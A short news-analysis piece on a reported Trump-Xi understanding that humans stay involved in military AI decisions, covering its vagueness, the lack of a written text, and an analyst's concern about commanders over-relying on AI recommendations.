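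Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, which the US government funds, reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding therefore rests on one American official's account, and outsiders can't tell what Xi thinks he accepted.

As Bessent described it, the understanding covers far more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. An analyst who spends 20 seconds approving a target is involved in the decision, so both armed forces could probably say that they already comply. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He wants experts to work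 out scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, which would help negotiators decide where human control matters most. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing and define "involved".
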